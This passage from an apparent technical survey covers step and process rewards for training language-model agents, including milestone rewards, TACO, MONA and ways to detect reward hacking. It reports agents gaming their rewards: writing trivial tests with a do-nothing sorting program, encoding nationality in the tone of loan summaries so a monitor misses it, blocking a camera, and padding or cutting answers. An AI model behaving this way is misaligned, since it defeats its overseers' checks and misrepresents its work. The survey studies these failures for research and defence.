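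The logarithm can also give a worse policy a higher reward, even when the estimates are well calibrated. A solver whose solutions always have p_T = 0.5 receives an average reward of −0.69. A solver with p_T = 0.99 for half its solutions and 0.1 for the other half is right more often, 54.5 percent of the time rather than 50, but receives an average of −1.16.

In practice CRM held up well. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 57,000 problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. These are the averages of their results:

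| Reward model | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | – |
| PURE | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| PRIME | – | 44.5 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 49.7 |

With the ordinary PRM, reward rose quickly while accuracy fell and replies became repetitive. This did not happen with CRM, but its lead is uncertain because each model answered each question only once and some of the benchmarks are tiny. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, adding answer checks lowered CRM's score from 43.3 to 33.3 percent, a difference of three problems.

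It isn't clear why CRM remained stable. If every step can only lose reward, a very short reply is safest. Replies did shrink when the researchers used the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores, which creates the same incentive. They also shrank when CRM's reward was 1 − h_t instead of its logarithm, although that version rewards extra steps. CRM's training may have made it better at recognising replies that fail to reach an answer, but the experiments don't test this.

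*GRPO-VPS* measures the probability the solver assigns to the correct answer at different points in its reasoning, instead of using a learned estimate. The method requires a known answer for every problem.

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns step rewards from outcome labels alone. It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines the reward for a whole solution as a log-ratio between two language models. Because a language model's probability for a text is a product over its tokens, the log-ratio splits into a reward for each token:

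r_t = β log(probability under the reward model / probability under a reference model),

where β sets the scale. Training adjusts the reward model until the total predicts whether the answer is right. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the solver's latest attempts and adds the outcome reward to its step rewards. If the solver finds a kind of wrong solution that scores highly, the next update should lower that score. A fixed PRM has no such defence.

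However, the labels constrain only the total reward across steps. Rewards of 1 and 1 for two steps fit a right answer as well as 3 and −1 do, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the credit for each step remains ambiguous. In their comparison, a reward model of this kind was usually the worst at guiding a search step by step. Yet *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step labels brought no improvement. PRIME also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), so it cannot be used for tasks with graded results.

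### What the outcome check lets through

Errors in an outcome check affect any method that relies on it, and gating can make their effects worse. If the check had mistakenly passed attempt C in the opening example, C would have earned 4.0 under gating and ranked first, well ahead of A. C would also have ranked first in a comparison among only the answers that passed the check, because its steps have the highest total reward.

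Weak checks are common in programming. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) deals with agents that repair programs that won't compile. Checking only that the program now compiles would also reward shortcuts, such as commenting out the faulty code or making a function return at once. The method therefore gives these shortcuts at most half the reward and reserves the rest for repairs that agree with a reference repair. It scores steps only in attempts that compile, and uses the scores only to weight each step in the update. Training can still reinforce the steps of a shortcut that compiles, but good step scores can't raise its overall reward.

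Even a perfect outcome check doesn't show that the rewarded steps produced the answer. In *ReCode*, the reward model scores the reasoning and the tests check the program, but nothing in the reward checks that the program follows the reasoning. When Fan and colleagues built their set of test pairs, they found programs that passed despite flawed reasoning, and programs that failed despite sound reasoning because of details such as a missing import. A solver could therefore earn the full reward by writing sound reasoning alongside a program it had arrived at in some other way.

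Among olympiad problems that both solvers got right, PAPO's solver explicitly verified its answer in 47.7 percent of solutions, compared with 22.7 percent for the solver trained only on answers. In one case it solved a short logarithm equation and then substituted the result back in, while the other solver gave the same answer without checking. Such checks can catch mistakes, and PAPO's accuracy did rise. But the checks may also add nothing, because the process term would reward a check that always ends in agreement as much as one that can find an error, provided that the answer was already right and the judge rated the check highly.

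## Milestone rewards for agents that act over many steps

When an agent browses the web, searches a database or runs tools, a program can often check intermediate results directly, such as whether the agent has opened a certain page or picked up an object. No process reward model then has to judge a line of reasoning. But even an accurate check confirms only that the agent reached the milestone, which may not have brought it closer to finishing the task.

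*MileGPO* records two attempts that illustrate the difference in WebShop, a simulated online store with 1.18 million products. The agent had to buy a shirt in kelly green, youth fit and size x-small for less than $40. In both attempts, it found the same $16.99 shirt and selected the right colour and size. In one, it then bought the shirt without selecting the youth fit, which earned a score of 0.9 for a partial match but counted as a failure. In the other, it took 28 actions, most of which did nothing, but it selected all three options and succeeded.

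### Four tests for a milestone

A good milestone reward passes four tests:

- The agent needs the milestone to reach the goal.
- Reaching it raises the chance of success.
- The agent can't collect the payment twice.
- The agent can't undo the milestone and keep the payment.

Selecting the youth fit passes the first test because the purchase fails without it. Reading customer reviews does not pass, since an agent can complete the purchase without doing so, and rewarding it would put efficient agents at a disadvantage.

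A milestone can be necessary without making success much more likely. Every purchase requires opening a product page, but if the agent opens one in nearly every attempt, doing so barely changes its chance of success. Opening the page of a shirt that meets all the requirements raises that chance much more. The right measure is the advantage, which compares the chance of success just before and just after the action. The success rate among attempts that reach a milestone can be misleading on its own, because a good start may make both the milestone and success more likely.

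The successful attempt clicked on x-small seven times. If every click had earned a reward, the agent would have collected seven rewards for the same choice, much as the boat collected repeated rewards from its targets. Rewarding only the first click would fix this, but the agent could still select kelly green, collect the reward and switch to another colour before buying. The designer could check the options at purchase, or deduct the reward when the agent changes the colour. A potential makes that deduction automatically. It also prevents repeated rewards, since selecting the colour again only restores what the agent lost.

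### When milestones outweigh the goal

Even milestones that pass all four tests can favour the wrong policy. Suppose policy A reaches all the milestones in 95 percent of attempts but finishes the task in only 20 percent, perhaps because it spends too many steps checking its choices. Policy B reaches all the milestones in 60 percent of attempts and finishes in 50 percent. Finishing is worth 1, and the milestones are worth m in total, which the agent receives only if it reaches all of them. The average rewards are

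A: 0.2 + 0.95m
B: 0.5 + 0.6m

A comes out ahead once 0.35m is greater than 0.3, or when m exceeds about 0.86.

| Milestone reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| m = 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| m = 2 | 2.10 | 1.70 |
| Any m, paid as a potential | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Three milestones worth 0.3 each would therefore be enough to favour A, even though each is small compared with the reward of 1 for finishing. Training that moved an agent from B to A would be decoupling in the exact sense, because the agent's step reward would rise from 0.6m to 0.95m while its chance of success fell from 50 to 20 percent.

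In the last row, reaching the milestones raises a potential from 0 to m, and the potential returns to 0 when the attempt ends, including when time runs out. Without discounting, this final deduction cancels the milestone rewards, so B wins for any value of m. With ordinary milestone rewards, the designer would have to choose m without knowing which policies the agent might later learn.

### A search agent with five rewards

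Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives a timeline of a real case. The agent answered questions by searching for information, and its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

reward = F1 + grounding − search cost − redundancy − invalid actions.

F1 measured how closely the words of the answer matched those of the known answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measured how far the retrieved passages supported the answer. The other terms penalised searching too often, repeating similar searches and writing malformed tool calls.

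Grounding fails the second test when the agent can copy a wrong answer from a passage as easily as a right one. The agent could also avoid all three penalties and still be wrong. In the timeline, exact match is the share of held-out questions on which the agent gave exactly the known answer:

| Training step | Training score | Exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improving |
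| 1000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search |
| 1302 | Collapsed | Poor | Replies grew until they hit the length limit |
| 1416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit already doubled |

In the text, Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302, but the timeline shows that exact match had fallen well before then. By step 1302 the training score had collapsed too, so the split must have come earlier. Verma also says the agent learned to search a lot, which is hard to reconcile with about one search at step 1000 and a penalty for searching. It may instead have learned to search once and give an answer that overlapped with what it found.

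Since a longer limit didn't prevent the second collapse, Verma blamed the structure of the reward and changed it to

reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1) × (the other four terms),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The multiplier F1·σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

This example uses invented scores and combines F1 with only the grounding term, at a weight of 0.5. One agent has an F1 of 0.4 and a grounding score of 0.5 on every question, while another has 0.3 and 0.9. The plain sum gives the less accurate agent the higher reward, 0.75 against 0.65. The new formula gives the more accurate agent 0.46 and the other 0.38.

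Verma reports that this change stopped the reward hacking. However, the multiplier also applies to the penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer is not penalized for repeated or malformed searches. Applying the multiplier only to grounding would keep those penalties.

Some of the agent's failures happened because it ran out of turns. Allowing it four turns raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that needed several searches. An agent like policy A, which reaches its milestones but doesn't finish, may need more turns rather than a different reward.

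### Combining milestones with the final result

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* presents a method called BEACON, which uses fixed rules to detect milestones from the environment's responses. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the milestones are events such as picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, they are page changes that lead towards the product. ScienceWorld, which simulates experiments, reports subgoals directly.

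BEACON rewards every action that leads up to a milestone, and the actions closest to it earn the most. With the method's setting of γ = 0.95, the rewards for a segment of five actions total 4.5 times the milestone reward R, and those for a segment of ten total 8.0 times R, so adding up these rewards would encourage the agent to delay reaching the milestone.

BEACON avoids this by comparing each action's reward with the average reward per action among attempts that reached the same milestone. If one attempt took five actions to reach it and another took ten, that average is about 0.85R. The differences from the average add up to 0.26R for the shorter attempt and −0.51R for the longer one, so training favours the shorter one. BEACON then adds the ordinary GRPO advantage, which depends on whether the whole task succeeded.

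These are the success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| BEACON missing half the milestones | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| BEACON with random milestones | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| BEACON without the outcome advantage | 23.4% | 67.9% |

The improvement was largest on long ALFWorld tasks, where success rose from 53.5 to 92.9 percent. Random milestones gave almost no benefit, so the choice of milestones mattered, not just the division into segments.

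The last row shows how much depended on the final result. The paper's explanation is that ALFWorld agents can reach milestones by actions that later lead to failure, while WebShop's milestones are more closely tied to success. Another possible reason, judging from the formula, is that BEACON compares only attempts that reached a given milestone, so without the outcome advantage an agent loses nothing by stopping before the next one. Training on milestones alone did raise ALFWorld success above the untrained model's 4.1 percent, but not by much.

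Each result comes from one training run and 128 test tasks. The WebShop baseline may also be weak, since *MileGPO* includes an earlier GRPO result of 71.4 percent with a model of the same size. BEACON's lead over that result would be about four points, though the set-ups may differ.

### Finding milestones in past attempts

BEACON needs someone to write its detection rules. MileGPO instead looks for milestones in eight attempts at the same task. It merges the attempts into a graph in which each distinct observation is a point and each action leads from one point to another.

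An earlier method, GraphGPO, used such a graph to reward actions by how close they brought the agent to a successful ending. This often failed to separate good actions from bad ones. Among pairs of actions taken from the same state, 54.4 percent in ALFWorld and 72.7 percent in WebShop got equal credit.

MileGPO treats a state as a likely milestone if attempts that visit it succeed more often than the group as a whole, and if many of the successful attempts visit it. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed. Four attempts visit a certain state, and three of those succeed. The state gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the higher success rate and 0.75 for appearing in three of the four successful attempts. A smaller term reflects how well connected the state is in the graph.

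States that recur in failed attempts and never appear in successful ones can be labelled *traps*. The agent earns reward for moving towards milestones and loses reward for moving towards traps. A final adjustment gives more weight to milestones that the agent reached by getting closer to the goal, or by an action that succeeded more often than the alternatives from the same state.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | WebShop |
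|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| Milestones with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| Milestones weighted by their scores | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Milestones with equal weights did slightly worse than GraphGPO, which uses no milestones. Inferred milestones can therefore reduce performance unless the method distinguishes reliable ones from unreliable ones. The full method's lead on WebShop is uncertain, because GraphGPO's own published result there was also about 78.6 percent.

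Weighting the milestones helped only partly. The comparison covered 569 pairs of actions to which GraphGPO had given equal credit. Both actions in a pair were taken from the same state, but one belonged to a successful attempt and the other to a failed one. Weighted milestones ranked the successful attempt's action higher in 26.5 percent of pairs, compared with 17.0 percent for equally weighted milestones.

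The two shirt purchases come from the paper's example of such a correction. MileGPO gave more credit to the successful attempt's first search, for shirts under $40, than to the failed attempt's search, for shirts costing $40 to $50. But both searches listed the same $16.99 shirt. The failed attempt seems to have gone wrong only when it didn't select the youth fit, so the method probably gave less credit to the wrong action. With eight attempts per task, an early difference can easily coincide with success without causing it.

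MileGPO also shares a flaw with the bicycle reward, in that it doesn't penalize moving away from a milestone. The paper states that its rule is not policy-invariant shaping. In practice, the method compares each action with others from the same state and doesn't add up the milestone rewards that follow, so the agent can't accumulate a large total by going back and forth. The update also still includes the final result.

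### Subgoals written by another model

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a list of subgoals for each web task. For reviewing a to-do list on the software site GitLab, for example, the subgoals are to log in, open the list, read it and open the first item.

Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79 percent succeeded, so about a fifth failed the task despite completing them all. Only 60 percent of successful attempts completed every subgoal, so many subgoals weren't strictly necessary. The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to success than whether all of them were completed. In a random pair of one successful and one failed attempt, the successful one had completed the higher share about 84 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

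Their training method, MiRA, uses a model that learns to estimate progress, P, from 0 to 1. Each action earns

α[P(next state) − P(current state)],

in addition to the reward for finishing. Losing progress costs as much as gaining it earned, so going back and forth doesn't pay. But P doesn't return to zero at the end, and the agent keeps α times whatever progress it made. If completing every milestone in the earlier example counted as full progress, policy A would still win once α exceeded 0.86.

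Wang and colleagues say they don't follow strict potential-based shaping. They also say the progress model doesn't bias the best policy away from completing the task, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. They also restrict the progress signal to successful attempts, which gives the model little chance to learn when completed subgoals still lead to failure.

The results were still good. After learning from demonstrations, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model completed 30.9 percent of 165 web tasks. Reinforcement learning without the progress model raised this to about 35 percent, and the full method reached 43.0 percent. The share of attempts in which the agent got stuck fell from about 33 to 21 percent.

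However, the share of attempts that the agent ended with a wrong result rose to about 31 percent. Wang and colleagues give two reasons. Training strongly rewards successful endings, which encourages the agent to stop even when it is unsure. The AI judge that grades each attempt also tends to check that the agent reached the right final page without checking the details of its answer. Better subgoals wouldn't fix the judge's flaw. The result shows how an agent can complete the intermediate steps and still fail the task, though it isn't decoupling, because overall success rose. Wang and colleagues suggest gradually withdrawing subgoal rewards, as Zhao and colleagues did with their step reward.

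### Paying for a tool call that changes the answer

A tool call is a milestone that an agent can reach at any time, whether or not the call helps. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a call according to its effect on the answer. Their agents answer questions about images and can run code to crop, enlarge or rotate the images.

During training, the code makes the model give a short answer just before the tool runs, and another after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. The tool reward, Δ, is the second score minus the first. If the model misreads the number on a distant bus in a photo, then gets it right after enlarging the photo, Δ is 2. If it reads the number correctly both times, Δ is 0.

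The method also uses the two answers to decide which parts of the attempt get the ordinary outcome advantage:

| Before the tool | After the tool | Δ | Parts that get the outcome advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 | The whole attempt |
| Right | Right | 0 | Reasoning before the tool |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Reasoning before the tool |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | Tool call and later reasoning |

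A useless call therefore gets no credit for a right answer, and a misleading call doesn't count against the sound reasoning before it.

On twelve benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 68.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent for the best earlier agent of its kind. The two had different training data, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the reward alone. On five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0 percent. Giving the outcome advantage to every part of the attempt lowered this to 70.0 percent, and replacing the difference between the two scores with their sum lowered it to 67.5 percent.

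The version that used the sum improved fastest at first but ended below ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues explain that the agent learned to write its answer early, where both checks would copy it. A correct early answer earns 2 under the sum but nothing under the difference. The tool reward's own contribution is less clear. The twelve-benchmark average stayed between 67.7 and 68.1 percent as the reward's weight varied from 0.05 to 0.5, and Feng and colleagues report no result with the weight at zero.

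They describe Δ as a change in potential but call this "a soundness argument" rather than a full guarantee, because the checks are approximate and GRPO normalises the rewards. A more basic problem is that the potential doesn't return to zero at the end, so an agent can gain reward by being wrong before it uses the tool.

With the weight of 0.15 that Feng and colleagues use, and ignoring normalisation, an attempt that is right throughout earns 1. An attempt that starts wrong and ends right earns 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3. A policy that always withheld the answer until after the tool call, and was then right 90 percent of the time, would average 0.9 × 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.07, which is more than a policy that was always right from the start would earn. Feng and colleagues don't report that their agents did this, and the small weight limits the incentive.

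### Why group normalisation weakens the guarantee

Group normalisation does not harm potential-based shaping if the training code first adds up each attempt's shaping rewards and penalties, which then cancel as described earlier.

Milestone rewards and later deductions may not cancel if the code normalises them separately. Suppose an agent gains 0.5 at a milestone and loses 0.5 at the end. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for rewards and 1 for deductions, dividing by it turns the two amounts into 2 and 0.5. The agent then keeps a net reward of 1.5, ignoring the averages that the code also subtracts.

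TACO normalises the outcome reward and the tool reward separately. Suppose all eight attempts at a question end with the right answer in the right format, but one was wrong before its tool call. The outcome advantages are all zero, so only the tool reward affects this update, however small its weight. The attempt that started wrong gets a tool reward of 2 and the other seven get 0. Normalisation turns these into 2.47 and −0.35, and a weight of 0.15 reduces them to 0.37 and −0.05.

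Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences. In MileGPO, two actions from the same state might have the same distance-based reward but milestone corrections that differ by only 0.01. If only these two actions are compared, normalising their total rewards gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, the same as if the rewards had differed by 1.

To limit this effect, MileGPO normalises the distance-based reward with and without the milestone correction. On ALFWorld it then applies only a fifth of the resulting change, which reduces the two advantages to 0.14 and −0.14. On WebShop it applies the whole change but subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.01 stays at 0.01.

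## Step approval that ignores outcomes on purpose

Most of the repairs so far tie step rewards more closely to the final result. Some safety researchers want to do the opposite, because they don't trust anyone's measurement of the result.

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argued for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They started from the difficulty of specifying a good outcome. Nobody can write a complete rule against side effects that people would object to if they understood them. Developers therefore reward a measurement that can't fully separate good results from results that only look good, and training favours whatever raises that measurement. Once a system finds it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the work, training will reward the tampering or corruption too, even if no overseer understands the plan.

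Their alternative is to judge work by its method. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, a system could answer a question about iron supplements by searching for studies, discarding those with a high risk of bias, and summarising the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves. The approach could also help with tasks whose results come too late to train on, such as forecasting decades ahead.

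The last premise is that once developers tune all the parts of a system together for its overall results, the parts lose their separate meanings, and this is hard to reverse. Stuhlmüller and Byun conclude that developers should learn to supervise steps long before they urgently need to.

The boat and the padded solutions support the premises about measurement. The telescope is weaker support because its engineers had also spent years testing the parts. People learn to recognise a good method largely from past results, so they may judge methods poorly on unfamiliar problems. Ought also concedes that training a whole system on results can almost always improve any single metric, and that such systems beat more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. One reader replied to Ought that people might make better use of their limited attention by specifying outcomes.

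### How MONA removes the reward for setting up later steps

OpenAI counts it as a safety benefit that its process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that approving steps isn't enough if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. An agent can then learn a step that looks fine but also sets up an undeserved reward later. They call this *multi-step reward hacking* when the undesired strategy works only if the agent combines at least two steps.

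Their method is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In state s_i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a_i with the highest value of

r(s_i, a_i) + E[γr(s_(i+1), a_(i+1)) + γ²r(s_(i+2), a_(i+2)) + …],

where E is the average over what might happen next. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a research team that spends months on the question, but the forecast must not depend on what happens after the action. Training is *myopic*, meaning that later rewards don't count, as if γ were zero. The training code splits each attempt into one-step attempts, adds the approval and runs the usual algorithm. Delta also leaves later step scores out of a step's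 credit, but it keeps the reward for the final answer.

The overseer's forecasts limit how well the agent can do. In the earlier loop example, finishing from B earns 4, while going back to A is worth 3.24 if the agent behaves well afterwards. The agent learns to finish if the overseer correctly forecasts 3.24 for going back. But if the overseer forecasts 4.5, the agent learns to go back every time, and more experience doesn't correct the mistake. An equally wrong potential would have left the best policy unchanged, because potential-based shaping still counts the later rewards.

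Under this limit, the agent can still exceed the overseer's skill. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals the future reward an expert would get after it, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the future reward under an optimal policy, the agent finds an optimal policy.

MONA relies on the overseer's judgement to link steps to the goal, so poor judgement can still cause decoupling. Unlike in the accidental cases, the designer has deliberately cut the link to outcomes, and the agent gains nothing from setting up a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with a causal diagram, in which an agent has an incentive to control anything through which its action can affect its reward. That includes every later state and reward in ordinary training, but only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval in MONA.

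### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

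Ten copies of one easy test earn the same reward for validity and correctness as ten varied tests. If the program then passes all the easy tests but would have passed only, say, 60 percent of the varied ones, ordinary training credits the extra 0.4 in reward to the choice of tests. MONA gives both sets equal credit, so it doesn't train the agent to prefer the easy tests.

On a problem that asked for a sorted list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA agents earned less of the measured reward than ordinary agents but did better on held-out tests.

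The set-up helped produce this contrast. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and the length penalty made trivial programs more attractive. *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) reports that the agent sometimes wrote a long chain of if-statements containing the expected answer to each test. MONA doesn't prevent this hack, because it takes only one step, but the length penalty removed the incentive to use it.

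In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. By design, the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Decisions based on the applicant's cash flow were right 70 percent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

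The ordinary agent scored well above the 0.4 limit without alerting the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities this way greatly lowered the ordinary agent's score but left the MONA agent's unchanged at about 0.4. MONA gave up more than half of the possible reward, but the part it gave up all depended on information the agent wasn't supposed to use.

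The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality. The difference between the two agents therefore came mostly from the short horizon rather than the approval.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The attempt ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push in two. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Attempts last at most 50 steps, so pushing in a second box always increases the total reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed released results in which ordinary training with PPO ended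 with reward hacking in 91.5 percent of attempts and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

MONA also removed the hack from an agent that began training by always using it, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack. But the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which most overseers would not have. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task reliably, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera.

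The researchers also describe a fourth environment, where ordinary training and MONA led to similar behaviour. Two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but returned to competitive bidding, just as they did under MONA.

### Winning approval within a single step

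Under MONA, an agent can still earn reward by making its next step look good. MONA can't prevent sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, because a model can do this in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step is easier to judge than a long plan and can do less damage. They advise developers to keep steps small enough to evaluate accurately and to combine MONA with better methods of oversight.

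The reply is reasonable about danger, but less so about usefulness. The trailer-editing agent kept inspecting footage even though each turn's credit excluded later step rewards. Under MONA, an overseer who always approves of one more careful look would produce the same behaviour, and no outcome reward would counteract it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah expect most single-step hacks to be useless but fairly harmless in this way.

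### How outcomes leak back into approval

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the forecasts for the loan applications by checking what happened next. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The agent quickly learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the profitable decision. Hacking returned even though training was still myopic, because the approval now included the later reward.

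The continuation labels in *Math-Shepherd* also depend on outcomes, so they would break MONA's rule too. Farquhar and colleagues rank six sources of approval, from the safest to one that is the same as ordinary training:

| Source of the approval | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that fit the overseer's own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Plans the overseer can follow |
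| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | Hacks the predictor foresees but doesn't report |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks the overseer completes without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | Anything ordinary training would reward |

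The leak could also happen gradually. If a developer retrained the loan overseer after each round to prefer summaries that had led to high rewards, the overseer would come to prefer a slightly hostile tone about English applicants, because summaries with that tone had done well. The next round would then reinforce the tone, even though no update looked beyond one step. Not retraining the overseer on the agent's results prevents this, but it also gives up the most direct way to correct bad forecasts.

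In a comment on the 2025 post, Shah recommends a limited exception for agents that use computers: letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action. This should prevent simple mistakes, and it reveals little about later rewards.

Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of attempts. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. The second classifier also needs examples labelled as hacking. MONA is useful mainly because it should work when the overseer can't recognise hacking, so needing these labels removes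 part of its advantage.

### Lost performance and long-term aims

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in a 2016 Go match that experts first took for a blunder. Go has an exact outcome reward, so it doesn't need MONA. They recommend MONA when the outcome measurement is unreliable and people can't judge the agent's strategy. In January 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of the time.

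Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, argues that this kind of approval could limit a powerful system so much that it would achieve nothing significant. He wrote the post about process-based supervision, an earlier version of the idea, and added MONA to the title in 2025. Shah agrees that the two are the same. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. Only someone who has followed the whole project can tell whether that is useful. The overseer would have to pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals, because the agent has no reason apart from the overseer's approval to prefer the one that advances the design.

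Requests for information are also hard for the overseer to judge. If the agent says it is unsure about a laser safety rule and asks to buy a $225 copy of the standard, the overseer can't see whether the agent already knows the answer. Training therefore rewards requests that seem likely to resolve the agent's uncertainty, whether or not they do.

Part of the reply is that people can recognise a good plan they couldn't have invented, especially if the agent explains it. Shah also expects an agent to remain useful despite occasional mistakes by the overseer. If the overseer wrongly approves opening a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, they can approve going back at the next step, though this slows the agent down. Shah takes no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes. The experiments can't settle the dispute, because the language-model tasks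 had only two steps and the overseer needed no knowledge of a long project.

Byrnes grants that the method stops training from reinforcing small, unnoticed acts of power-seeking that happen to help with a task. But he expects a capable agent to develop aims about the distant future anyway, because predicting the future helps it predict what the overseer will approve. Training would preserve those aims as long as they led to approved steps, and the agent might act on them later in a situation unlike any in training. Farquhar and colleagues agree that removing the incentive for long-term hacks may not stop an agent from pursuing them. Byrnes bases his prediction on systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and says it may not hold for language models.

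## Detecting the gap between step scores and results

Training reward can keep rising while an agent's behaviour separates from the final goal, so developers need a second measurement to compare it with. The easiest measurements use records that training already produces, while others require stored solutions, thousands of extra completions or a separate trial run.

### Watching a training run

The most direct test is to plot step reward next to accuracy on held-out problems. If the reward also has an outcome term, that term needs its own curve, since the total can rise while the outcome reward falls if the step reward rises by more. For the search agent with five reward terms, this plot would have shown accuracy falling at least 300 updates before the training score collapsed.

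*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controlled version of this comparison. An AI judge with a planted bias, such as favouring answers that praise themselves, supplied the training reward, and a judge without the bias provided a second score for comparison. With two of the biases, the training reward kept rising after the unbiased score had flattened or begun to fall. With two others, concerning format and tone, the scores did not diverge in this way, but the models still did worse on their main benchmarks than models trained without a bias (27.3 against 33.3, and 43.2 against 47.4). Those differences may partly be chance, but they suggest that performance can suffer even when the two scores do not diverge. The judges marked whole answers rather than steps, but the comparison works the same way for both.

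Held-out accuracy is noisy. For a solver that gets 40 percent of problems right, one attempt at each of 30 problems gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 500 problems, it is about 2 points.

Flat accuracy is also harder to interpret than falling accuracy. Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and training raises the chance of success at each step from 50 to 70 percent. The chance of finishing the task rises from 0.1 to only 2.8 percent, and a test of 30 attempts would still contain no successes about 42 percent of the time. The step reward would be rising because the agent was getting better at each step, but the chart would look like decoupling.

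Some warning signs need no known answers at all:

| Change during training | Possible problem | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| More steps or longer solutions | Padding or splitting | The solver has learned to check its work |
| One step per solution | Merging | A change of layout |
| Much shorter solutions | Stopping before the answer | More direct methods |
| Repeated text | Padding or a general collapse | Working that is naturally repetitive |
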